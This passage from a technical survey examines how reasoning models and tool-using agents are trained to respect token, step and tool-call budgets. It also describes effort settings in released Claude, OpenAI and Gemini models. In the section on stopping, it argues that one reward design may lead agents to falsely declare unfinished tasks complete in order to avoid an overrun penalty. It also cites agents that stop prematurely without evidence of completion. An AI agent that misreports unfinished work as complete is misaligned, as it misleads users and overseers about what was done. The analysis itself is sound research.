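Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens and an inference cap of 8,000. Average response length was within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics and within 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. The cap was more than twice the largest target, so it can't explain these results, and the model must have learned to stop according to the target in the prompt.

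The 3 percent figure overstates how closely response length matches the target. It compares the average length with the target, so long and short responses cancel out. If half the responses to a 1,000-token target had 500 tokens and half had 1,500, the mean error would be zero. The table gives both the mean error and the root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, for L1-Exact before and after 500 more training steps.

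| Subject | Mean error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% → 3.2% | 18.4% → 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% → 10.9% | 31.4% → 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% → 23.6% | 42.6% → 33.5% |

Longer training made individual math responses much more consistent and roughly halved the mean error elsewhere, but it slightly lowered accuracy at high targets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that a model that keeps strictly to its target has less freedom to continue on a hard problem. The errors on general knowledge were largest at high targets, probably because such questions don't need 3,600 tokens of reasoning.

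The target affects how the model reasons as well as when it stops. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the largest real part of an expression in complex numbers. When told to think for 512 tokens, it adds 104,976 and 186,624 incorrectly, takes the square root of the result and answers 625.6. When told to think for 3,600, it gets the sum right and correctly answers 540.

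### New subjects, but not new budgets

The tests on law-school admission questions, graduate-level science and general knowledge show that L1's length control carries over to new subjects. All four test targets lie inside the range of 100 to 4,000 tokens that L1 was trained on, so the tests do not show whether length control carries over to budgets outside that range.

Anyone who wants L1 to reason for longer would need to know whether it still stops on budget when the budget is above the range used in training. On AIME 2025, L1-Exact solved 22.5 percent of the problems and L1-Max solved 21.5 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the starting model. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with a longer context would let L1 match its starting model. That would extend the trained range, but it would still be unclear whether L1 stops on budget above the new limit.

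Later work has also mostly tested budgets within the trained range. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used the same four targets to test L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

Naver used both LCPO rewards to train a commercial model. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the prompts included the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with N drawn from 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Training used the exact reward for about 300 steps and the maximum reward for about 100. The range is four times as wide as L1's but contains only five numbers, so the model could have learned a separate response to each number rather than a general relation between the number and the length. Testing it with budgets of 3,000 or 12,000 tokens would help distinguish the two. The report's evaluations limit reasoning to 4,096 tokens,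 so they do not test larger budgets, either within the training range or above it.

The closest thing to a test at a higher budget is in *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used a 32-billion-parameter version of L1-Max as a baseline and gave it a limit of 8,192 tokens. The model's thinking averaged 1,199 tokens on grade-school math problems, 3,832 on contest math and 4,984 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. If this version was trained on L1's original range of budgets, the LiveCodeBench average would mean that many responses exceeded the largest budget used in training.

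Even so, the result would not show whether the stated limit had any influence, because only one limit was tested and any response under 8,192 tokens complies with it. The starting model averaged 5,225 tokens on the same programming problems without a stated limit, so the L1-Max version may have been reasoning for about as long as it normally would. The grade-school problems suggest more strongly that the limit had an influence. The starting model needed only 263 tokens for them, while L1-Max used 1,199, and a reward for staying under a limit gives no reason to write more. The first stage of LCPO, which rewards long responses to large targets, might have trained the model to do so.

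Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how well L1 follows targets above 4,000 tokens, or of how long its reasoning is when the prompt omits the length instruction. Both tests would be easy to run because the L1 models are public. A researcher would set the inference cap at 64,000 tokens, request 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and then run the model without the length instruction. If the lengths level off near 4,000 tokens, the model learned to adjust its length only up to about that point. The run without the instruction would show whether LCPO changed the model's default length or only its response to the instruction.

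### Showing the model how much is left

L1 is given its target once and must then track its own length. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, argue that the model needs continuous reminders. Their software divides the stated budget into eighths and inserts a special token at each division to show the fraction remaining. A marker appears every 500 tokens with a budget of 4,000 and every 1,000 tokens with a budget of 8,000. Every budget uses the same set of markers.

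Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model imitates about 41,000 worked solutions that already contain the markers. Each prompt includes "Please answer within B tokens", where *B* is the length of the solution rounded up to the next multiple of 50. Wen and colleagues left out solutions whose reasoning was longer than 10,000 tokens.

The second stage uses GRPO, first with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally with a random mixture of the four. A response of *n* tokens receives

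*r* = 0.7 · 𝟙[correct] + 0.15 · 𝟙[right format] + 0.15 · max(1 − *γ* · ((*B* − *n*) / *B*)², 0)

The coefficient *γ* is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one over it. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a 3,000-token response earns 94 percent of the length term and a 5,000-token response earns none. Length affects the score much less here than in LCPO. A correct answer far over budget can still score 0.85, while a wrong answer exactly on budget scores at most 0.30.

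Wen and colleagues tested the models with budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens. Their software ended the reasoning at the budget and prompted the model for an answer, but they also recorded natural compliance, the share of responses that finished without being cut off. The table shows natural compliance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 after each phase of reinforcement learning.

| Budgets trained on so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
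|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| 6,000 to 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| 6,000 to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Random mixture added | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The finished model complied with a 2,000-token budget four times in five and with larger budgets at least 95 percent of the time. But some of this compliance probably comes from generally shorter reasoning. Training on small budgets raised compliance at every budget, including 10,000 tokens, where it should not have changed if the model had only become better at reading the number. The random mixture then lowered compliance at 2,000 tokens by 7 percentage points, which is consistent with responses becoming longer again.

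Compliance is a weak test of whether a model follows the stated budget, because a model that always stops at 1,500 tokens complies with every budget in the table. The share of the budget used is more informative. Among responses that finished in time, BudgetThinker's used more of the budget than those of ThinkPrune, a model trained with GRPO to reason briefly but without markers. ThinkPrune often stopped well before it had to. BudgetThinker's markers also worked better than no markers, and better than markers every 50 or 250 tokens.

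Reminders seem to help untrained models as well. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three language models wrote summaries and biographies to a requested length. They came closer to that length when software reported the current length as they wrote than when the prompt stated the target once.

BudgetThinker's largest test budget, 10,000 tokens, exceeds anything in its reinforcement learning but not the longest solutions in its supervised stage, so this is not a clean test of a new budget either. Markers may extrapolate better than a bare number, because a model that has never seen a budget of 40,000 tokens has still often seen the marker for one eighth remaining and may have learned to wrap up there. But with that budget it would have to reason for 5,000 tokens between markers, compared with at most about 1,250 in training.

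### When a varying number has no effect

L1 and BudgetThinker might suggest that a model will learn to use a number as long as the number varies and the reward depends on it. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, found a case where it did not. Their prompts end with a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort", a numerical relative of the effort levels in released models. A correct answer earns its reward only if

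*n* < *r* · 2.5 · (average length of the model's correct answers to that problem)

where *r* is the stated effort as a fraction. At 20 percent effort, an answer has to be shorter than half the average, and at 100 percent it can be up to 2.5 times as long. Early in training, the model wrote about as much at every effort level. The differences developed only as training went on, and they then carried over from mathematics to law-school admission questions, science and general knowledge. Kleinman and colleagues trained and tested the model over the same range, 20 to 100 percent.

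In a separate experiment, they replaced the percentage with a number of points, *p*, between 1 and 5, which the prompt offered for a correct answer. One version of the training used the reward

*r* = 𝟙[correct] − (*λ* / *p*) · *n*

With *λ* = 0.0001, a 3,000-token response loses 0.3 when the prompt offers one point but only 0.06 when it offers five. The model could have earned more by writing longer responses when the prompt offered more points. Instead, its responses became shorter for every number of points *p*, and their length did not depend on *p*. When the penalty was ten times larger, length varied with *p*, but only within a narrow range and below 2,000 tokens on every test set. With the original effort reward and the same points in the prompt, the model learned to adjust its length.

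Shortening every response may have already earned most of the available reward. Adjusting length to the stated budget would then have added a smaller gain, which the model did not learn to get under the weak penalty. A model may therefore learn only to be brief, even when the stated budget is accurate and adjusting to it would earn more reward.

### Training with one constant budget

Training puts even less pressure on a model to use the stated budget if the number never changes. Zavidnyi and colleagues kept the number fixed for each model in their false-budget experiment. They trained one model with prompts that all truthfully stated a 4,000-token budget, and another with prompts that all truthfully stated a 16,000-token budget. They tested both under a 64,000-token cap, once with the same budget statement as in training and once with nothing in the prompt about length.

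| Model | Tokens with sentence | Tokens without | Accuracy with sentence | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 4,000 in the sentence | 23,400 | 27,300 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Trained at 4,000 | 2,500 | 5,600 | 38.3% | 52.2% |
| Starting model, 16,000 in the sentence | 23,400 | 27,300 | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Trained at 16,000 | 9,300 | 10,600 | 59.4% | 65.0% |

(All figures are for AIME problems, and each trained model comes from a single run.)

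With the false budget in the prompt, both models stopped well short of the stated number of tokens on average, so the cut-off did not cause their brevity. Stating the false budget also lowered their accuracy, because they reasoned less than the software would have allowed, and longer reasoning would have solved more problems.

Most of the shortening from training remained when the prompt didn't state a budget. Without that sentence, the outputs of the model trained at 4,000 tokens more than doubled in length but were still about 80 percent shorter than the starting model's. The increase restored only an eighth of the tokens lost in training, compared with about 7 percent for the model trained at 16,000.

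Accuracy recovered more than length did. Both models regained roughly a third of the accuracy they had lost relative to the starting model. The model trained at 4,000 gained nearly 14 points by using about 3,100 more tokens per problem, so it had been stopping when further reasoning would still have raised its accuracy considerably.

The Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no mention of length in its prompts averaged 5,000 tokens and scored 48.1 percent. The model trained with the sentence stating the limit had similar results when tested without that sentence, averaging 5,600 tokens and scoring 52.2 percent. Telling the model about the limit during training therefore did little to confine the shortening to prompts that mention a limit. Its main effect seems to have been a further reduction when the sentence is present, from 5,600 tokens to 2,500.

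At 16,000 tokens, even that addition is doubtful. The sentence shortened the starting model's responses by 14 percent and the trained model's by 12 percent. The model apparently learned nothing new about the sentence, although every training prompt included it.

Moving the sentence that states the budget did not help. Zavidnyi and colleagues also put it in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, and trained a separate model with a 4,000-token budget for each position. Under a 32,000-token cap, the position made only a marginal difference to length and accuracy.

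### Why a constant number teaches so little

When the same sentence appears in every training prompt, a response would earn the same reward if the sentence named another number or were missing. GRPO therefore does not push the model to shorten its responses only when the sentence is present, rather than on math problems in general. The model may still learn to tie some of the shortening to the sentence, since it predicts each token from text that includes the sentence. That would explain the drop from 5,600 tokens to 2,500.

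Even this drop doesn't show that the model adjusts its response length to the number in the prompt. It may have learned to give short responses whenever the prompt mentions a reasoning budget. One could test this by telling the model trained at 4,000 tokens that it has 16,000. Longer responses would show that the number has some effect, whereas responses that stayed near 2,500 tokens would show that the model treats any stated budget the same way. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested each model only with the number from its own training, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

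LCPO makes the target in the prompt informative, because the same 1,500-token answer scores 0.85 when the target is 1,000 tokens and 0.25 when it is 4,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest both training under several caps and telling the model how much compute is available. Their prompt is a poor test of the second idea because its sentence never changes, and L1 tests the idea only up to 4,000 tokens.

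Varying the budget in training prompts still wouldn't determine how the model behaves when a prompt states no budget. To preserve the starting model's full reasoning in that case, a developer could leave the budget sentence out of some training prompts, but the cap on those attempts would also need to be high enough for long solutions to finish and earn a reward. This would give up some of the savings that led the developer to cap training, but only on the prompts without a budget.

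## Agents with budgets for steps, tool calls and tokens

An agent works through a task in many turns, and waiting for a tool's result between turns doesn't end the task. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where agents carry out requests by writing Python, the agent stops by calling the function `complete_task`. Until then, the software keeps giving it another turn.

A budget for an agent covers the whole run and can limit tokens, tool calls or steps, where a step is one turn. An agent that puts five calls to an app in one block of code uses five tool calls but only one step, so it can keep to a step budget without doing less. It also has to save a step for the end, because calling complete_task uses one.

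### One agent for many budgets

Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to work within budgets that changed from run to run. The budgets limited steps, API calls or generated tokens on AppWorld, and turns on BabyAI, a gridworld that the agent navigates through text. They trained a separate model for each combination of environment and resource.

Every training run drew one of six budgets at random. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. Messages at every turn showed the agent its remaining budget. Under most of the rewards, an agent could exceed its budget, and the messages then showed how far over it was. AppWorld runs lasted at most 40 steps for the larger model and 50 for the smaller one.

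The researchers measured two rates at each stated budget. Natural compliance is the share of runs that ended within the budget when nothing cut them off there. Success within budget is the share that ended within the budget and solved the task. The difference between the two is the share of runs that ended in time without solving the task.

### What an overrun costs

Suppose an agent has a budget of 20 steps and solves the task in 24, which is 20 percent over. The table shows what this run and a failed run of the same length would earn under the main rewards in the comparison. In every row, a success within budget earns 1 and a failure within budget earns 0.

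| Reward | Rule for going over budget | Solved in 24 steps | Failed after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Trunc | Software ends the run at the budget | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | No reward | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | Penalty grows evenly with the excess, up to 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Penalty grows with the excess, approaching 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
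| Dual | Linear-Mag's penalty plus a learned price of up to 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.60 to −0.10 |

If *x* is the excess as a fraction of the budget, here 0.2, Linear-Mag subtracts *x*/2 until the run reaches twice its budget. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts 2*σ*(2*x*) − 1, where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Dual's learned penalty rises when more than 5 percent of runs at a given budget exceed it, and falls when fewer do. Lamb and colleagues also tested a version with only the learned penalty, one that shrinks the reward for success exponentially as the excess grows, and two that penalize resource use before the budget runs out.

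These rewards give different incentives to an agent that has used its 20 steps without finishing. If it stops, it gets 0. If it works for four more steps under Linear-Mag, it gets 0.90 if it succeeds and −0.10 if it fails, so continuing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. Under Dual with the highest penalty, the chance has to be above 60 percent. Gate gives 0 whether the agent stops or continues, and Gate-Neg always makes stopping better.

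Gate can still teach an agent to keep to its budget, because it reinforces behavior that succeeds within the limit. If one run in a group succeeds within budget, the runs that went over get a negative score, which also penalizes the actions the agent took after the limit. With Trunc, the agent never takes those later actions, so training cannot discourage them.

### How well the agents kept to their budgets

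Telling an agent its budget achieved little without further training. Before that training, the larger model finished within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, across the whole range of budgets. Within a budget of 36 steps, it solved 37 percent of AppWorld tasks, and the smaller model solved 19 percent.

The model trained with only the task reward also saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. It solved more tasks than the starting model, but it used about the same amount whatever its budget was, and it complied poorly with the budget.

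Lamb and colleagues set the training budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the number of steps this model used, which lets us estimate how poor its compliance was. If it used the same number on the test tasks, it would have kept to a 10-step budget in about 1 percent of runs, a 22-step budget in about half and a 29-step budget in about 90 percent. High compliance at 29 steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent takes its budget into account, and compliance at 10 or 15 steps is much stronger evidence.

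The stronger penalties improved both compliance and success within budget. Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, but no reward produced perfect compliance at every budget. For success within budget, the researchers averaged each reward's shortfall from the best result at each budget, over both environments and model sizes:

| Reward | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
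| Dual | 2.9 |
| Gate | 3.3 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | 6.0 |
| Trunc | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | 14.0 |

Linear-Mag probably did worst because it penalizes overruns so lightly. A success at twice the budget still earns 0.5, more than stopping in time without an answer. Most of these results come from one training run per method. When the researchers repeated the Linear-Mag run twice, success at intermediate budgets differed by about 10 points between runs, so the order of the top three methods is unreliable.

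Trunc is the closest equivalent of a cap on reasoning, except that the agent knows the limit. Every training run stayed within the budget because the software cut it off there, and Lamb and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the agent has learned to stop without a cut-off. Their written comparison of Trunc with Gate is about success, which was about 4 points lower with Trunc. Letting runs continue past the budget made training more expensive, but it apparently helped the agent learn, even though those runs received no reward.

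### Following the number, or using less of everything

As with BudgetThinker, comparing how much an agent uses at different budgets is a better test of whether it follows the stated budget than checking whether it stays within the limit. With step and token budgets, the trained agents generally used more when the budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. With API-call budgets, they made many more calls on hard tasks than on easy ones, but changing the budget had comparatively little effect on the number of calls. Training with API-call budgets seems mainly to have taught the agents to adjust to the difficulty of the task.

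Agents with step budgets also learned to fit more into each step. With a 10-step budget, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 API calls per step in the runs that finished in time. With 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6. The model trained with only the task reward made about one call per step at every budget. In a BabyAI example, an agent with seven turns sent a seven-move route as a single action and finished in four turns.

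Batching several actions into one step is a sensible way to use a step budget, but it makes the number of steps a poor measure of how much an agent does. An operator who wants to limit an agent's effects on the outside world should count its actions, because an agent under a tight step limit may take more actions before anyone can look at the results.

The prompts gave advice suited to each resource, such as batching. Every model received this advice, so it can't explain the differences between rewards. But the researchers did not test the penalties without the advice, and agents might respond less to a number alone.

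### Budgets outside the training range

Some of the tests used budgets that the agents had not seen in training. These are the ranges for the larger model:

| Resource | Budgets in training | Budgets in testing |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld steps | 10 to 29 | 4 to 36 |
| AppWorld API calls | 10 to 29 | 6 to 36 |
| AppWorld tokens | 896 to 3,904 | 896 to 3,904 |
| BabyAI turns | 5 to 34 | Same six values |

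The token tests included new budgets between the training values, but none outside their range. The tests for steps and API calls went below and above the training range. The better agents kept their advantage in compliance and success at all these new budgets.

The tests with budgets larger than those in training were mild, though. A budget of 36 steps is only 24 percent above the largest in training, and more than 90 percent of runs would probably meet it even if the agent ignored the budget. These tests don't show whether an agent trained on budgets of at most 29 steps would pace itself over 100, and the 40-step limit on runs ruled out testing that.

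Lamb and colleagues also tested the agents on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving apps absent from training. The stronger rewards again generally led to higher compliance and success. The larger model's success within budget kept rising after the stated budget passed 29 steps. The agent may have used the extra steps well, but the measure would also rise if its behaviour never changed, because a task solved in 31 steps counts as a success under a budget of 32 but not 29.

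The last test used ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts, on which none of the agents had trained. With budgets of 2 to 14 steps, mostly below the training range, the stronger agents still generally did better than both the starting model and the model trained with only the task reward. Their budgeting therefore transferred to new tasks and tools, but the way they acted stayed the same because the researchers had adapted ASTRA to use AppWorld's Python interface and nearly the same instructions.

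All the models, including the starting model, received messages stating their total and remaining budget in every run, so we don't know whether the trained agents would return to longer runs without them. A researcher could test this by removing the messages and raising the limit to a few hundred steps.

### Training with one turn limit and testing with another

Other researchers trained agents under a single limit on turns or tool calls and then raised it. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld with at most 50 turns and 32,000 tokens per run, then allowed it 100 turns and 61,000 tokens. The table gives the share of tasks solved on the ordinary test set, averaged over four runs.

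| Model | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8% | 32.4% |
| Trained model | 79.5% | 83.2% |

The starting model gained more from the higher limit, as it did in the experiments with capped reasoning, but here it remained about 51 points behind the trained model. The trained model gained most on difficult and unfamiliar tasks, and its score on the harder test set rose from 54.6 to 66.1 percent. In a separate experiment on software repair, a model trained with 80 turns improved from 47.9 to 50.2 percent when given a larger budget.

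Two differences from the capped reasoning experiments probably explain why the trained model stayed ahead. First, the starting Qwen3.5-4B model could already solve most contest problems given enough tokens, so a tight cap could suppress an ability it had. The starting agent here failed most AppWorld tasks even with 100 turns. Second, Pu and colleagues chose a training budget large enough for the successful runs they had seen on hard tasks, much as the *e3* recipe does. On average, the token cap cut off only 0.18 percent of training runs. The turn limit may have mattered more, because the average run used 42.5 of its 50 turns.

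When the researchers raised the limit, they also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, from 0.9 to 0.6. Part of the improvement could come from the lower temperature, so the size of the gain from the higher limit is uncertain.

*ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training limits. The researchers trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to solve contest mathematics with Python, one with at most 10 tool calls per problem and the other with at most 50. They then tested both with limits from 2 to 256 calls. At 256, the version trained with 50 calls scored 83.0 percent and the version trained with 10 scored 77.7 percent. Under tight limits, the version trained with 10 calls did better. Training with a tight limit on tool calls therefore makes a model less accurate than training with a looser one when more calls become available,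 and a tight token cap has the same effect. Both versions trained with an 18,000-token context and had 32,000 tokens in the test, so they had more room to reason as well as more calls.

Loosening the training limit can lower accuracy. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), an agent explores an unfamiliar database before it writes a query. Raising the training limit from 8 turns to 10 improved accuracy considerably. With a limit of 12, the average number of turns shot up during training and accuracy fell sharply, perhaps because nothing discouraged redundant exploration. The best combination was 10 turns in training and 15 in use, with an accuracy of 64.9 percent, so the agent could evidently make use of a few more turns than it was trained with.

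*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained agent's advantage over its starting model grew as the turn limit rose. Under tight limits the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the starting model did better. The paper attributes this to agent training mainly improving the ability to carry out long tasks, which helps little in a short run. Models trained to reason under tight token caps showed the opposite pattern. They had learned to reach answers quickly, so their advantage was largest when tokens were scarce. Whether raising a limit helps a trained model therefore depends heavily on whether its successful training runs were long or short.

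### When the limit is not what stops the agent

Raising a limit has no direct effect on an agent that stops well before reaching it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this with search agents built on released models. The agents answered BrowseComp questions, which require persistent web searching, and the researchers changed only how many searches and page visits the software allowed.

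| Model | Searches allowed | Average searches made | Runs that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same number of searches when its limit more than tripled. It stopped because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck. Most of its answers were wrong, so there was good reason to continue. Flash hit the lower limit much more often and searched more when the limit rose, but its accuracy barely improved.

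By contrast, the limit stopped coding agents that were still making progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8 percent with at most 50 tool calls, 53.2 percent with 60 and 63.0 percent with 70. When the limit rose from 50 to 60, the average number of calls rose from 46.0 to 50.7. Each run could add at most 10 calls, so at least 47 percent of runs must have been hitting the limit of 50.

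Liu and colleagues then gave the agents a running count of the calls they had used and the calls remaining. With 100 searches allowed, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6 to 14.6 percent. With the count and a limit of 10 searches, the agent scored 12.8 percent, about the same as with 100 searches and no count. On the coding tasks, the count raised the score under a 50-call limit from 36.8 to 55.4 percent, while the number of calls stayed about the same. The instructions for the search agents also recommended a strategy for each level of remaining budget, such as three to five varied queries when plenty was left. Some of the improvement may come from this advice.

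These agents benefited from seeing their budgets, even though they had no special training with them. The small starting models that Lamb and colleagues tested did poorly with similar information. Larger models may be better at using a stated budget without training, although the tasks and prompts also differed.

### Finished, or out of budget

An agent may end a run because it has finished, because it wrongly believes it has finished, or because it expects to run out of budget. Natural compliance counts all three equally. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the task's requirements. It also defines the opposite error, continuing to act after giving a final answer. An agent can make either error while staying within its budget.

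The reasons are especially hard to tell apart in AppWorld, because an agent can stop only by calling complete_task. Under Gate-Neg, an agent that is about to run out of steps earns more by declaring an unfinished task complete than by going over. Gate-Neg's high compliance may therefore include many false claims of completion, which would be consistent with its lower success within budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the fixed penalty makes the agent hesitant near the limit. A separate action for reporting that the budget is too small would let a trainer reward the agent for stopping early and honestly, and let the user know that work remains.

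BabyAI has less of this problem. A run ends when the agent completes its mission or reaches the 50-turn limit, so an agent can hardly comply with its budget by giving up.

Agents also declare tasks complete too early, when they could still finish them. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from partly completed tasks and allowed them four more decisions and three more tool calls. A standard controller ended the task without evidence that it was complete in 40 of 66 runs, while a method that ties stopping to such evidence did so in none. Preventing these premature endings did not reduce the number of tasks properly completed. When runs that started from completed work are also counted, the method reached a supported completion in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller.

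Search agents also sometimes stop too early. When an agent proposed an answer, Liu and colleagues had the software reply that budget remained and that it should consult more sources. This raised accuracy at first, then the gains levelled off. They also built a system that checks each proposed answer before deciding whether to continue. It scored 18.7 percent on BrowseComp when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and 24.6 percent when it used the rest of its budget for further attempts. So even with the check, the agent stopped too early on some questions.

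Judging that the budget is too small seems at least as hard. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether agents could predict if they would finish within their budget, on tasks including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent that realizes so late that it can't finish may have too little budget left to try a simpler approach or explain what remains undone.

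## Effort settings and adaptive thinking in released models

People who use a released model rarely know what token cap it was trained under, but they can adjust a few settings. Some settings cut the response off, like any inference cap, while others only influence the model, which still stops on its own. Developers document fairly clearly which settings do which, but they disclose little about how the models learned to respond to them.

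### How Claude's thinking budget became an effort level

Anthropic's earlier reasoning models accepted a token budget for thinking. In August 2025, its developer page *Extended thinking* described the budget as the maximum number of tokens Claude could use for reasoning, and said Claude might not use the whole amount, especially above 32,000 tokens. The September 2026 version of the page describes the budget as a target, not a strict cap. The service writes the number into the prompt, so the budget is stated to the model, like the targets in L1's prompts.

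Anthropic deprecated the manual thinking budget for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and from Claude 4.7 onward a request that includes one returns an error. These models use adaptive thinking, so they may answer an easy question without thinking, whereas a model with a manual budget thinks on every request. Amazon, which also offers Claude through AWS, says in *Adaptive thinking* that adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed budget, but gives no measurements.

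Developers now steer thinking mainly with five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than at a higher level. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the service writes the level into the prompt as soft guidance. Even at max, which puts no constraint on the length of thinking, Claude may skip thinking on a particular request. The effort level is only one of several things that determine when Claude stops thinking. When an agent is using tools, most of the reasoning typically comes right after the user's message, and thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

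If a developer doesn't set an effort level, the service uses the model's default, with the same result as if the developer had chosen it. Claude therefore always runs at a set effort level. By contrast, the small models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with a budget sentence behaved differently when it was missing.

The default effort level can change between versions. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a request that doesn't specify a level runs one level lower on the newer model. Anthropic also calibrates the levels separately for some models, so a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. A comparison of how long two models think at "medium" therefore partly reflects how the level is defined for each model.

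Effort affects actions as well as thinking. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and combine operations, much as the agents trained with step budgets did. Claude Haiku 5.5 is also more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, at low effort with a long agent prompt. A developer who chooses low effort just to save thinking tokens may therefore get unfinished work, even with plenty of tokens left.

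Ordinary instructions can also influence thinking. Adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages Claude to think on that turn, but telling Haiku 5.5 to answer directly without deliberating does not reliably reduce its thinking. In the July 2026 version of *Steering thinking*, Anthropic recommended trying the effort level first because it is calibrated, while the effect of an instruction depends on its wording. One would expect this difference if Anthropic trained its models specifically on the effort setting, but its guides do not describe the training.

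### The output maximum

Claude's `max_tokens` setting is a hard cap on the combined length of its thinking and answer. Anthropic says that the effort level and the budgets become part of the prompt, but does not say this about `max_tokens`. If the model can't see `max_tokens`, raising it should affect only the responses that the old limit cut off.

Anthropic's advice is consistent with this. A developer whose responses keep hitting the token maximum can raise it if the truncated responses needed the reasoning, or lower the effort level if the model was overthinking. Claude is more likely to reach the maximum at high effort and above, so Anthropic recommends setting a large one at those levels.

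OpenAI's models also separate guidance from a cut-off. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes the effort setting as guiding how much the model thinks. At any level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The `max_output_tokens` setting limits everything the model generates. If a response reaches that limit, the service marks it as incomplete, and the user may pay for the reasoning without receiving an answer.

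OpenAI's sample code prompts GPT-6.2 Astra to write a short program with a maximum of 300 output tokens, and includes a branch that prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" when there is no answer to show. The code would seldom need that branch if the model paced itself to the maximum. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjust the number after seeing how many tokens their own prompts use.

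### Gemini's budgets and levels

Google has also moved from token budgets to levels. Gemini 2.5 models accept a thinking budget, which can be set from 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google warns that the model "might overflow or underflow the token budget", depending on the prompt. Gemini 3 models use thinking levels instead. At the lowest level, "minimal", the model may still reason briefly on complex tasks.

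Google Cloud described the older budget as a soft limit in its March 2026 documentation and as an upper limit in August. In August it added that when a developer sets no budget, the model controls its own thinking up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens. It is unclear whether the model learned to stay below that maximum or the software ends its thinking there. Raising the maximum would have little effect if the model learned it, but would let the longest responses continue if the software enforces it.

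The table lists the settings that guide a model without cutting it off.

| Setting | What it gives the model | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude effort level | A level written into the prompt | The model's default, high or medium |
| Claude task budget | A running count of tokens left | No budget |
| OpenAI reasoning effort | Guidance on how much to think | The model's default, often medium |
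| Gemini 3 thinking level | Guidance on how much to think | The model's default |
| Gemini 2.5 thinking budget | A number of tokens to aim for | Most models adjust to each request |

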